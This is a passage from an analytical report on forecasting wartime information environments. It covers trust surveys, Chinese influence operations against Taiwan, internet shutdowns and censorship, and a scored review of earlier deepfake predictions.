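The largest survey appears once a year, so a war could begin and end between two editions. National polls are faster, but bombing, displacement and internet shutdowns make it difficult to reach a representative sample, and people may not answer honestly when their country is at war. Forecasting questions about trust in the first month of a war will often have no reliable source to resolve them.

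Casualties, censorship, defeats, scandals and elections can also each move trust by ten points or more, as the Ukrainian and Israeli figures show. In the experiments, exposure to fakes, labels or warnings usually changed attitudes towards the media by a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Even if that effect were real and lasting, a national survey could not separate it from these larger ones. There is less than a 10% chance that anyone will publish a credible estimate of how much fakes alone changed a country's trust in news within three months of the start of the next major war.

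Findings from one country also generalize poorly to others. The experiments described here took place in North America and Europe, mostly among people at peace. A warning that prompts Munich subscribers to return to their newspaper might not have that effect in Greece or Hungary, where just over a fifth of people trust the news. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a population under bombardment, and there are good ethical reasons not to.

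Some narrower questions are easier to forecast. Average trust in news in the *Digital News Report* moved by more than three points only in 2020 and 2021, so it has about an 80% chance of staying within three points of the previous edition in any given year, with or without a war. There is perhaps a 70% chance that trust in a national leader will rise in the first month after a foreign attack. That chance should be much lower if voters think the leader failed to prevent the attack, as many Israelis did in 2023.

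The most useful question is whether a politician now gains by calling an authentic video a deepfake. Researchers could test this without a war by repeating the liar's dividend experiments with current participants. In 2021 and 2022 the tactic worked in one test out of four. People have since seen far better fakes, and there is perhaps a 55% chance that a large new study would find a clear gain. If it did, forecasters could no longer expect authentic footage of a wartime atrocity to hold up against a flat denial as well as the videos did in those experiments.

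## What a war between great powers would change

The estimates so far assume that the next war will resemble recent ones. A war between China and the United States over Taiwan, or between Russia and NATO, would differ in who owns the platforms, who makes the AI tools and whether people near the fighting can get online. Forecasters have no direct evidence about such a war, so they have to rely on wargames, peacetime influence campaigns and smaller conflicts that shared some of its features.

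### What wargames can show

In a study published in January 2023, the think tank CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most games Taiwan stayed independent of Beijing, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. These games are weak evidence about the information environment because their rules cover ships, missiles and aircraft, and where a game includes public opinion, its designers have to decide how people react.

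Wargames are more useful for estimating how fast a war might move. RAND, an American research organisation, ran games of a Russian attack on the Baltic states in 2014 and 2015. Russian forces took at most 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga. Only two of the five disputed items from the 2026 Iran war with dated corrections were corrected within 60 hours. The 60-hour figure is probably too short now, because NATO has reinforced the region since RAND's games and Russia has lost much of its army in Ukraine. But even if the decisive phase lasted a week, some corrections would arrive after it had ended.

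### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The closest recent case of two nuclear-armed states fighting each other is the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India attacked on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-run Kashmir, and a ceasefire followed on 10 May. Both countries have large armies and huge online audiences, but neither owns a global social media platform.

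In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit losing two aircraft. It drew hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. Videos of old explosions and clips from video games also circulated as footage of the fighting between India and Pakistan. Indian television channels reported an attack on Karachi's port that had not happened.

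On 8 May, X announced that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts inside the country, under threat of fines and prison for its local staff. X objected but complied, and said that in most cases the government had not identified the offending posts. Pakistan, which had blocked X for more than a year, restored access as the fighting began.

Pakistan claimed on the first day of its May 2025 conflict with India that it had shot down five Indian jets. On 31 May, India's chief of defence staff acknowledged for the first time that India had lost aircraft, but he did not say how many. Both governments knew much more than they disclosed, and fact-checkers could not make them publish their records. Great powers would have at least as much reason to hide their losses.

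Four days of fighting can't show how platforms or audiences adapt. But the episode suggests that a government will order platforms to block whole accounts, rather than particular fakes, within days.

### Chinese operations against Taiwan

The US Department of War, quoted by DKI APCSS (2026), a Pentagon study centre in Hawaii, assesses that Beijing "almost certainly" sees influencing what people think as a key part of its pressure on Taiwan. Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, tries to measure these operations. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the Taipei Times (2025, 2026), and those for 2026 from AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026).

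| Period | Disputed or false items | Suspicious accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.33 million | 16,555 |
| 2024 | 2.16 million | 28,216 |
| 2025 | 2.31 million | 45,590 |
| January to September 2026 | over 2.5 million | — |

The 2026 figure is about 48% higher than that for the same months of 2025. The bureau linked the increase to Taiwan's local elections on 28 November, but the timing does not fit well. The bureau had already counted 860,000 items by early April, according to the Taipei Times (2026). If that was the first quarter's total, the next two quarters averaged about 820,000, so the flow did not grow as the vote approached.

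The counts also depend on what the bureau considers "disputed", and the bureau is part of the government the messages attack. Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwan's elections or spreading disinformation.

Chinese military drills are the closest thing to a rehearsal for war. Focus Taiwan's *CCP paired Taiwan drills with cyberattacks, cognitive warfare* (2026) reports that the bureau found more than 19,000 controversial messages from 799 abnormal accounts during the drills between 29 December 2025 and 2 January 2026. That is about 3,800 a day, well below the 2025 average of 6,300 a day across all subjects, so the figure probably covers only messages related to the drills. Even so, it suggests that the drills redirected existing accounts more than they increased the total number of messages.

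Accounts used in influence campaigns are often set up months before they are needed. Taiwan flagged nearly 2,700 accounts on Meta's Threads before the November vote, and Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports that almost all had opened in the previous four months, apparently in batches. Meta removed thousands of the accounts Taiwan flagged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*. The political scientist Chen Fang-yu described fan pages for sports, films and hobbies that appear about six months before an election and later slip in political messages. A state planning an attack could prepare the same way, so a surge of new accounts with no election approaching would be a modest warning sign.

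Chinese accounts are hard to identify. Chew (2026) reports in *Tackling doubt and distrust* that Taiwanese police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November and passed on 145, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. A senior police official said it was hard to tell whether the material came from China because the perpetrators hid their locations.

Foreign and domestic messages also mix. In 2021 a rumour began in Taiwan that the United States was hollowing out the chipmaker TSMC and would then abandon the island. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), media groups linked to the Chinese Communist Party exaggerated the existing rumour. Fact-checkers can refute a fake video of a landing much more easily than they can dispel a real fear that foreign accounts have amplified.

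#### The GoLaxy documents

In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, made them public. The documents describe a system called GoPro, which gathers data on individual social media users and produces content tailored to them. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that they include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and 2,000 other American public figures.

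In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages that could exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. This shows that the company had a plan and was ready to offer it to the Chinese state, but not that anyone carried it out. GoLaxy denies any government affiliation and any role in operations against Taiwan or Hong Kong (The Wire China, 2025), and nobody has publicly confirmed direct state control (Defense One, 2025). When The New York Times asked for comment, however, the researchers saw a section on government relationships disappear from the company's website.

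Sales documents also tend to overstate what a product can do. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes GoLaxy as part of a large, competitive Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly within China. The fake accounts researchers found in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage, and most systems in the industry still rely on human operators. Ohlberg expects generative AI to matter most abroad, because Chinese operators with good foreign-language skills are scarce.

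#### Effort and effect

Large campaigns often reach almost nobody. In October 2022 Twitter released posts from six fake networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, and linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran. DiResta (2026) recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, received no likes. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but only 200 were posting about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew the attention.

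The evidence of an effect in Taiwan is correlational. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found in a phone survey that people who got their news from influencers and fan pages agreed more with rumours linked to China. These sources may have persuaded them, or people who already distrusted the ruling party may have chosen these sources. Doublethink Lab has ties to the ruling party, whose 2026 candidate for mayor of Taipei, Puma Shen, is connected with the group.

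War could make these networks more effective, because worried people search for news and accept sources they would normally ignore. It could also make them less effective by making people suspicious of anything that sounds like the enemy, as Russia's invasion did in Ukraine.

### Rival platforms and rival AI industries

Iran and Russia had to reach foreign audiences mainly through American platforms and often used foreign AI models. China has its own platforms and models, including the video generators Seedance, Kling and Wan. Reviewers in the RA-Bench tests recognised fewer than half of the Seedance and Kling clips as AI-made. American companies make generators of similar quality, so in a war between China and the United States, AI fakes would probably favour one side less heavily than they favoured Iran in June 2025.

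Watermarks would help less than they have against Iran's embassies and newspapers. Chinese law requires AI generators to mark their output, but Beijing and Washington can both exempt their own operators. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. Either government can avoid this by running a model privately, which leaves no account for a company to trace or ban.

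Russia showed in 2022 how quickly a state can shut out foreign platforms. Its regulator blocked Facebook on 4 March, eight days after the invasion began, and restricted Twitter at about the same time. Also on 4 March, Putin signed a law that made "false information" about the armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The regulator blocked Instagram on 14 March, after Meta had temporarily allowed users in some countries to call for violence against Russian soldiers. Russia did not slow down YouTube until 2024, probably because too many Russians relied on it and had no good substitute.

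China blocked the main American platforms years ago, so it would have little left to block. Its public would see the war on Douyin, WeChat and Weibo, where the government can remove what it dislikes. American officials could restrict Chinese apps. A group led by American investors took control of TikTok's US business in January 2026, and Germany and Austria have since called for a similar sale of TikTok's European operations, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

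Blocking in open countries is slower and less complete. The EU banned RT and Sputnik within a week of the 2022 invasion, but in late 2026 France's media regulator was still issuing formal notices to make Meta, Telegram and X block accounts of sanctioned Russian media, according to EU DisinfoLab. Earlier letters had gone unanswered or led only to a loss of advertising revenue.

Taiwanese users argue about politics mainly on Facebook, Threads and YouTube, all owned by American companies. If the United States fought China, these companies would be moderating content about a war their own government was fighting. They have cooperated with Taiwan in peacetime, but deciding how to handle an authentic video of an American strike on civilians would be harder. The nearest precedent is from 2026, when the satellite company Planet withheld images of the Gulf at Washington's request. Social media companies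 would find it harder to hide a video that millions of people had already copied, but they could slow its spread without telling anyone.

### Shutdowns and censorship

Iran began its wartime internet shutdown on 18 June 2025, five days after the Israeli attack. Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), written with other digital-rights and network-monitoring groups, reports that Iran left its addresses in the internet's global routing tables, so many monitoring tools still showed the country as connected. Filters at the border redirected or blocked requests for foreign websites and let through only approved services. Traffic with the outside world fell by about 90%, while domestic services kept running. Some people got lost while fleeing because Google Maps no longer worked. Psiphon, a tool for evading censorship, still connected 1.5 million users at the height of the shutdown, about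 a third of its normal number.

Iran shut off the internet again on 8 January 2026, during protests, and partly restored it later that month. The wartime shutdown that followed was faster than the one in June 2025 and almost complete. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network that speeds up and protects websites, saw Iranian traffic collapse on the morning of 28 February, within hours of the first strikes. Traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level and stayed there for 87 days. When access began to return on 26 May, traffic peaked at 40% of the year's highest level.

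Some people in Iran stayed online throughout the blackout. Madory (2026) explains in *Internet and Airstrikes* that leaving most routes open let the government give selected users full access while blocking everyone else. It then cracked down on users who shared their connections. Iranian officials and embassies, many of them posting from abroad, kept up their meme campaign on X during the blackout. A closed country can therefore still flood open platforms elsewhere while most of its own citizens cannot contradict it.

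Democracies restrict footage too, though by different means. On 18 June 2025 Israel's military censor required prior approval for broadcasts showing the aftermath of Iranian attacks on military sites. JURIST's *Israel imposes sweeping censorship on foreign media* (2025) reports that the order covered personal social media accounts. Two days later ministers extended the rule to all combat zones and missile impact areas and made unapproved broadcasts a crime, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israel censors foreign press coverage of Iranian strike sites* (2025). Israel acknowledged more than 50 missile hits in that war, but AFP's *Censorship limits reporting on missile damage* (2025) warned that the full damage might never be known.

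In 2026 Israel also banned pictures of missile interceptions. The Times of Israel's *Tightened restrictions stifle press across Middle East, fogging coverage of war* (2026) reports that journalists could show civilian damage if they withheld the exact location. That condition makes geolocation harder. The Gulf states went further and banned filming or sharing footage of Iranian attacks. CPJ's *Criminalizing Truth* (2026) reports 313 arrests in Qatar alone.

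Governments have a real military reason for these rules. CPJ (2026) acknowledges that viral videos can show an enemy where its missiles landed and help it correct its aim. It also notes critics' view that Gulf governments used the war as a pretext to widen existing laws. The military reason would be stronger in a war between great powers, because both sides would have many more precise missiles to redirect. Similar bans are therefore very likely in Taiwan and in any NATO country under attack.

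### Cables and satellites

An attacker can also cut a country's internet links from outside. In February 2023 the two undersea cables linking Taiwan to its Matsu islands broke within a week of each other. Taiwan blamed Chinese vessels but could not prove intent. For some 50 days, about 14,000 residents had very slow internet over a microwave radio link. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of a cargo ship to three years in prison for cutting a cable to the Penghu islands.

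Taiwan's main island has about fourteen international cables, so losing one or two hardly affects its users. To isolate the island, an attacker would have to cut most of them, and could also strike the stations where they come ashore. Repair ships could not work safely in a war zone, so an outage might last as long as the fighting. NATO's European members are much harder to isolate. When ships damaged several Baltic cables in late 2024, operators rerouted the traffic and most users noticed nothing, because land lines connect the affected countries to their neighbours.

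Satellites can replace only part of a cable's capacity, and satellite networks can also be attacked. About an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network. Starlink, run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, then kept much of Ukraine's army and government online. Musk later confirmed that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk also owns X, so one businessman could control both a country's emergency connection and a major platform where the world sees what is sent over it. Taiwan could not agree on ownership terms with Starlink and turned to the European operator Eutelsat OneWeb for backup.

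These episodes suggest that if a great power attacked cables and satellites together, text messages and a few official videos would still get out of Taiwan, but most phone footage from ordinary people would not. None of the episodes shows directly what such an attack would do.

### What Washington has kept and closed

The United States has fewer public offices for exposing foreign influence than it had in 2024. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed that December after Congress let its authority lapse. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, halted its work on election disinformation at about the same time. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the Global Engagement Center's smaller successor. In August the director of national intelligence,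 Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center and plans to move its remaining functions elsewhere in her office.

Supporters of the closures argue that these offices pressed platforms to censor Americans. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, has accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the research project accused of being the proxy, replies that the centre sent the project 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers passed nine of them to platforms, which made their own decisions about how to respond. DiResta is defending her own work, but 15 tips is a small number for a censorship campaign.

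The intelligence agencies still collect information on foreign operations, although the public seldom sees it. Washington still approves of exposing some of these operations, as when Rogers praised X's announcement about the Chinese bot farm. The larger loss may be outside government. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of influence operations, including one run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. An organisation that investigates both sides is especially valuable when the United States is at war.

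Washington has also discouraged such scrutiny abroad. In October 2026 Canada, Lithuania and the EU's diplomatic service withdrew support from a disinformation conference in Vilnius, while France kept its support. In *Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics*, Jahangir and Fleck (2026) note that the programme included discussions of the United States as a source of foreign manipulation. In an opinion article, *Two Targets, One Tactic as US Sanctions ICC and Silences #DisInfo2026*, Sulzer (2026) cites a State Department cable that told embassies to convey American displeasure verbally, not in writing. European governments are building their own capacity, and the OECD has advised the Netherlands on setting up a unit that draws on French, Lithuanian and Swedish models.

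In a war over Taiwan, the fastest attributions would probably come from Taiwan's government, X and Meta. All three would have a stake in the result.

### An open war and a closed one

If Russia attacked a Baltic state and the phone networks mostly survived, thousands of residents would post real videos within hours, alongside AI fakes and recycled clips in a dozen languages. Now consider a Chinese blockade and then invasion of Taiwan. If China cut most of the island's cables, Taiwan banned filming of military sites, and American satellite companies withheld their pictures, outsiders would see official videos from three governments, a little phone footage, and whatever people elsewhere made up.

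| | Open network | Closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Many fakes among far more real footage | Fewer posts from the scene, but fakes face little competition |
| Detection | Checkers can compare several views of one event, but have too much to check | Checkers often have one clip and nothing to compare it with |
| Platform response | Labels, notes and payment rules, with some blocking of state media | Blocking and government orders matter more than labels |
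| Public trust | People dismiss particular images that hurt their side | People near the fighting depend on their own government's account |

The 2026 Iran war gives some idea of how much closure matters. Iran went offline on the first day, censorship covered Israel and the Gulf, and satellite images soon became unavailable. Yet AI's estimated share of fact-checked war claims was only 20% to 25%, against about 20% in June 2025, when Iranians could post freely for the first few days. Closure may raise the share by five or ten percentage points, but recycled footage would probably still be in the majority, because old videos of explosions can fill a gap as easily as new fakes.

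The effect on detection would be larger. In March 2026 a second photographer's pictures settled the dispute over the victims in Niloofar Square. In a closed war there may be no second photographer, and people would trust a detector's verdict more than they should. Some disputes about strikes and sinkings would probably last until the war ended. An open war would produce more false claims of fakery in total, because there would be more authentic images, but investigators could resolve most of the important ones within days.

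Trust is the least certain of the four. A closed war might keep measured trust in leaders high, since people would have few competing accounts and good reasons not to criticise the government to a pollster. Doubts could emerge later, when the connection returned and people compared what they had heard with what had happened.

A war between great powers would be open in some places and closed in others. Russians would see a closed war while Estonians saw an open one, and Taiwan could go from open to closed within hours. If China invaded Taiwan, there is perhaps a 70% chance that Cloudflare's data would show Taiwanese internet traffic below half its previous level for at least a week during the first month. If Russia attacked one or more NATO members, the chance of such a drop in at least one of them is closer to 15%, with most of the risk in the small Baltic states.

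## Earlier forecasts about deepfakes and how they turned out

People have been making predictions about deepfakes since at least 2018. Many of the deadlines have passed, so those predictions can now be checked, unlike forecasts about a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states.

### A bet over cocktails

In June 2018 some AI researchers were betting cocktails on whether, by the end of the year, anyone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that drew more than two million views before someone debunked it, according to a report reposted as Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT, thought the financial interest in such videos was obvious and wondered, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

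Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probabilities into a single forecast, posted a version of the bet as *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*. Its 81 forecasters gave this a 20% chance, and no such video appeared. The first obvious candidate came in July 2024, when Elon Musk reposted a mock advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, and the repost got more than 100 million views. The video's maker had labelled it a parody, so it might not have counted as a yes.

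Few of the warnings about deepfakes before the 2020 US election were precise. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collected about a dozen. Senator Marco Rubio said a realistic fake video could throw the country into "tremendous crisis". The law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney wrote that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", a prediction that no single election could disprove. In a survey published in June 2020, 42% of respondents thought it very or extremely likely that someone would use deepfakes to mislead voters that year.

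The most discussed fake in the last months of the 2020 US presidential campaign was a doctored video of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which President Trump tweeted. A year earlier, the security firm Nisos had forecast that deepfakes would not be widespread in disinformation campaigns during the 2020 election cycle. Meneses calls this a clear minority opinion, but others shared it. Camille François, of the network-analysis firm Graphika, said in Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019) that deepfakes were not her first worry.

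Meneses argues that the warnings prevented the harm by leading platforms to write rules, California and Texas to pass laws, and the public to become more alert, while the cost of a good deepfake deterred other would-be makers. If so, the forecasts were wrong partly because people heeded them. Later events suggest that cost mattered most. Warnings, laws and platform rules were still plentiful in 2025, but good generators had become cheap, and AI fakes multiplied. Automatic blocking probably doesn't explain the absence of deepfakes in 2020, since the winning program in Facebook's detection contest that year missed more than a third of the deepfakes.

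### How 90% of video became 90% of the internet

The most quoted forecast about synthetic media began as a guess by Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-made video. Nina Schick interviewed him for her 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, and he thought synthetic video might reach 90% of all video content in as little as three to five years. Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traced the figure from a New York Times article through *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report by Europol, the EU's police agency, to Schick's book. Schick had also used the figure in an article for UnHerd.

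| Where | Forecaster | What would be synthetic | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick's book, 2020 | Riparbelli | Up to 90% of video | 2023 to 2025 |
| UnHerd, 2020 | "Some experts" | 90% of online video | 2025 to 2027 |
| Europol, 2022 | "Experts" | Up to 90% of online content | 2026 |
| The New York Times, 2023 | "Some experts" | Up to 90% of online content | "Within a few years" |

As people repeated the estimate, they attributed it to several experts instead of one person with a product to sell, and applied it to everything online instead of just video. Schick, writing for a British accountants' institute, acknowledged that the estimate might be ambitious, but later versions left out that caution.

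Riparbelli's deadline has passed and Europol's has almost passed, but nobody can check either forecast. Any lower figure would satisfy "up to 90%", as Reason pointed out, and nobody has counted all the content or all the video online. The nearest measurement covers only text, so it can't test Riparbelli's forecast for video. According to the claim-checking site Lenz, the marketing firm Graphite sampled about 65,000 web articles and estimated that AI was writing more than half of new ones, a very large change in a few years.

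### Ukraine in 2022 and the elections of 2024

In one of two warnings about Ukraine that Europol describes, the United States said before the invasion that Russia was planning a fake video to justify an attack. Europol calls the video a deepfake, but American officials had described a staged film with actors and corpses, which needs no AI. Russia did not base its public case for war on such a film, and it is impossible to know whether the disclosure was the reason.

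In early March 2022 Ukrainian officials warned that Russia might release a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering, and on 16 March one appeared. This is among the best forecasts in the record because it was specific about the person, the message and the war, and came true within two weeks. But viewers ridiculed the clip and Ukrainian soldiers kept fighting. The broader expectation that deepfakes would shape the war was at least three years early, as Russian AI videos became common only in 2025 and 2026.

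About half the world's population lived in countries holding elections in 2024, and earlier warnings often described a fake released too late to rebut. In *Is That Real?*, McKenzie (2023) reported that University of Virginia experts were concerned that last-minute deepfakes could turn an election. Five weeks later, two days before Slovakia's election, fake audio circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, appeared to discuss rigging the vote. His party narrowly lost. The timing matched the forecast, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, which would be very hard to show in a close race.

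Deepfakes disrupted the 2024 elections less than forecasters had warned. In January 2024 a robocall using a clone of Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. It reached at most about 25,000 people, and Biden won easily. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, examined 78 recorded uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the main elections, though Meta had an interest in reporting a low number.

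Recorded Future's *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) disagreed, asserting that deepfakes had had "tangible impacts" on elections. The company, which sells threat intelligence, had identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in a year, a small number for so many elections. The 2024 warnings of a flood of deepfakes were therefore wrong, but nobody can rule out that one fake decided a close race.

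### The forecast that fears were overblown

In October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier published a counter-forecast, calling fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown" in its title. They argued that demand limits the spread of false content more than supply does, and doubted that personalised messages would persuade many more people than ordinary ones.

The 2024 elections went largely as they expected. Much of the war evidence also fits their forecast, because AI's share of fact-checks rose without any sign that many people changed sides. The forecast is still hard to score because it had no deadline and "overblown" depends on whose fears are meant. A rise in the number of fakes doesn't count against it, since they predicted that extra supply would matter little. The fake Evin Prison video counts somewhat against it, because it deceived news editors who had no particular wish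 to believe it.

Other sceptics made riskier forecasts that proved wrong. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" and argued that people now expected them so much that nobody would be fooled. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* correctly disputed this. Millions of people have since seen AI-generated war videos, and many believed they were real.

*Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), a forecast for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, is more useful because it contains several separate predictions. Hwang expected more deepfakes but limited effects, and thought propagandists would often prefer simpler tricks such as miscaptioned pictures. Both predictions were right. But he expected widely shared generators to become the easiest to catch, because detectors could be trained on plenty of their output. In tests on current commercial video generators,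 detectors caught few more fakes than random flagging would. Hwang thought the greatest danger lay in a few tailored fakes that states held back for a crucial moment. The Evin Prison video fits that description closely, though most of the popular fakes in the wars with Iran came from ordinary commercial tools.

### Scores from forecasting sites

Metaculus forecasts are the easiest to check because the questions have deadlines and outcomes. In Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), 211 forecasters judged whether a damaging deepfake would make a major news source's front page. The answer was yes, although "real damage" left room for judgement. In Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), 187 forecasters estimated the chance that a politician in a G20 country would blame a defeat on a deepfake before 2025, and none did.

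The last forecast before a question closes can flatter the forecasters, because by then most of the time for the event has run out. Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which averages performance over the life of the question. For a yes-or-no question, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

A forecast of 50% scores zero, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The crowd scored −51.7 on the question about a politician blaming a deepfake, the same as someone who gave the right answer a 35% chance and the wrong answer 65% throughout. The table converts the scores for the other two questions in the same way.

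| Event | Outcome | Last forecast | Equivalent constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a 2018 US candidate passes two million views | No | 20% | 23% |
| Damaging deepfake makes the front page in 2023 | Yes | 75% | 62% |
| G20 politician blames a defeat on a deepfake before 2025 | No | 1% | 65% |

The last forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.03, which is excellent. The constant equivalents average about 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Three questions are far too few to measure skill, and one question accounts for most of the difference. But anyone preparing for a war needs the early forecasts, which on this evidence are much less accurate than the last ones.

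Other questions were difficult to settle. Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) closed at 66%, but its answer depended on how Meta described the accounts it removed. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* stood at 26% during the 2024 campaign. To count, a fake had to reach at least 100,000 voters, far more than the New Hampshire robocall did, and many people had to keep believing it after it was exposed, which would be hard to measure. In another Manifold market, on faked audio, a trader had to ask for a resolution, and another user leaned towards "no" by default because nobody had offered a clear case.

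Forecasts that a fake would start a war have failed so far. Senator Ben Sasse warned in 2018 that deepfakes could "spur military conflicts around the world". Schick, whose book was the source of the 90% figure, was more sceptical. In 80,000 Hours' 2021 podcast *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, she blamed hysterical reporting for the fear that a fake video could convince an American president that North Korea was about to launch nuclear weapons. Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official* resolved "no" in October 2025, as no such fake had led to a military incident involving American troops. In the closest case, which Meneses recounts, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup in January 2019 after mistaking a real video of the ailing president, Ali Bongo, for a fake.

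### Betting on the war and leaning on a reporter

Real-money prediction markets can also damage the evidence they depend on. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile landed in open ground near Beit Shemesh, about 500 metres from homes, and hurt nobody. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported it in a short blog post. Users of the betting site Polymarket had money on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. According to KWIT (2026), the rules counted a missile that got through as a strike, but not falling fragments of an intercepted one.

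Fabian's few sentences were therefore keeping some bettors from winning, and they wanted him to write that the object was an interceptor fragment. Gambling Update's *Polymarket bettors tried to make a reporter change his story about Iran* (2026) reports attempted bribes as well as death threats. In one WhatsApp message, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the sender gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". Fabian made the threats public in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026) instead of changing his report. Polymarket banned the accounts and promised to pass their details to the authorities.

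Something similar may have happened in Ukraine. In November 2025 someone changed ISW's map of the front near Myrnohrad shortly before Polymarket settled a bet that depended on it. ISW confirmed that the change was unauthorised and removed it, but there is no public proof that a bettor was behind it.

Betting has given people a motive to distort war reporting, and some have acted on it. The danger is greater when a single reporter or map settles the bet, which is likely in a war that few journalists can reach. A bettor could also fake a picture of wreckage for a few dollars.

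### EDMO's forecast of November 2025

EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) predicted that AI's share of disinformation would "further increase in the future" from 12% in October. Dheeshma (2025) used stronger wording in *OSINT Pulse*, a summary by an Indian fact-checker, describing the trend as "unlikely to slow".

The share was above 12% in at least eight of the next eleven months, but it fell to about 11% in May 2026. EDMO's forecast was therefore right if judged at New Year or in September, but wrong if judged at the end of May. Dheeshma's version did worse, because the rise slowed and even reversed for a time.

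### Who was right, and about what

The alarms mostly came too early. The 2018 bet was about six years early, and the fears for 2020 and 2022 concerned tools that few people had. By 2025 the tools existed, and some of the old warnings about deepfake quality had become accurate. Lyu (2026), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, wrote six weeks before the war on Iran that deepfakes could reliably fool non-experts on social media. Viewers average about 60% accuracy in detection tests, so "reliably" is too strong in general, but it is nearly true for the best generators.

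Sceptics who said that detection would keep up with deepfakes, or that a wary public would not be fooled, were wrong within about five years. Those who said that deepfakes would seldom decide anything large still have the stronger case. This is partly because researchers may be unable to separate a fake's effect on an election or a battle from everything else that influenced the outcome.

Forecasts of the volume of AI content did better than forecasts of its effect only when they predicted the direction of change. Hwang and EDMO were right that the volume would grow, but none of these forecasts predicted its level well, and the boldest, the 90% figure, was useless. Forecasts of a particular fake could be very good when they came from people who knew the adversary, as the Ukrainian officials did.

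Forecasters can reasonably start with a probability below 5% for any new claim that a single fake will decide a named election, battle or surrender. If someone with inside knowledge names the target and the message, the probability that the fake will appear should rise much more than the probability that it will succeed.

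## Which indicators can be forecast

To be forecast, an indicator needs a clear definition, a public data series that exists before the war, a source likely to keep publishing during it, and a cause stable enough to extrapolate. Checking for these before giving a probability catches most of the obvious flaws in a forecast. For example, the forecast that 90% of online content would be synthetic was flawed from the start because nobody was measuring the synthetic share.

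### Four tests for an indicator

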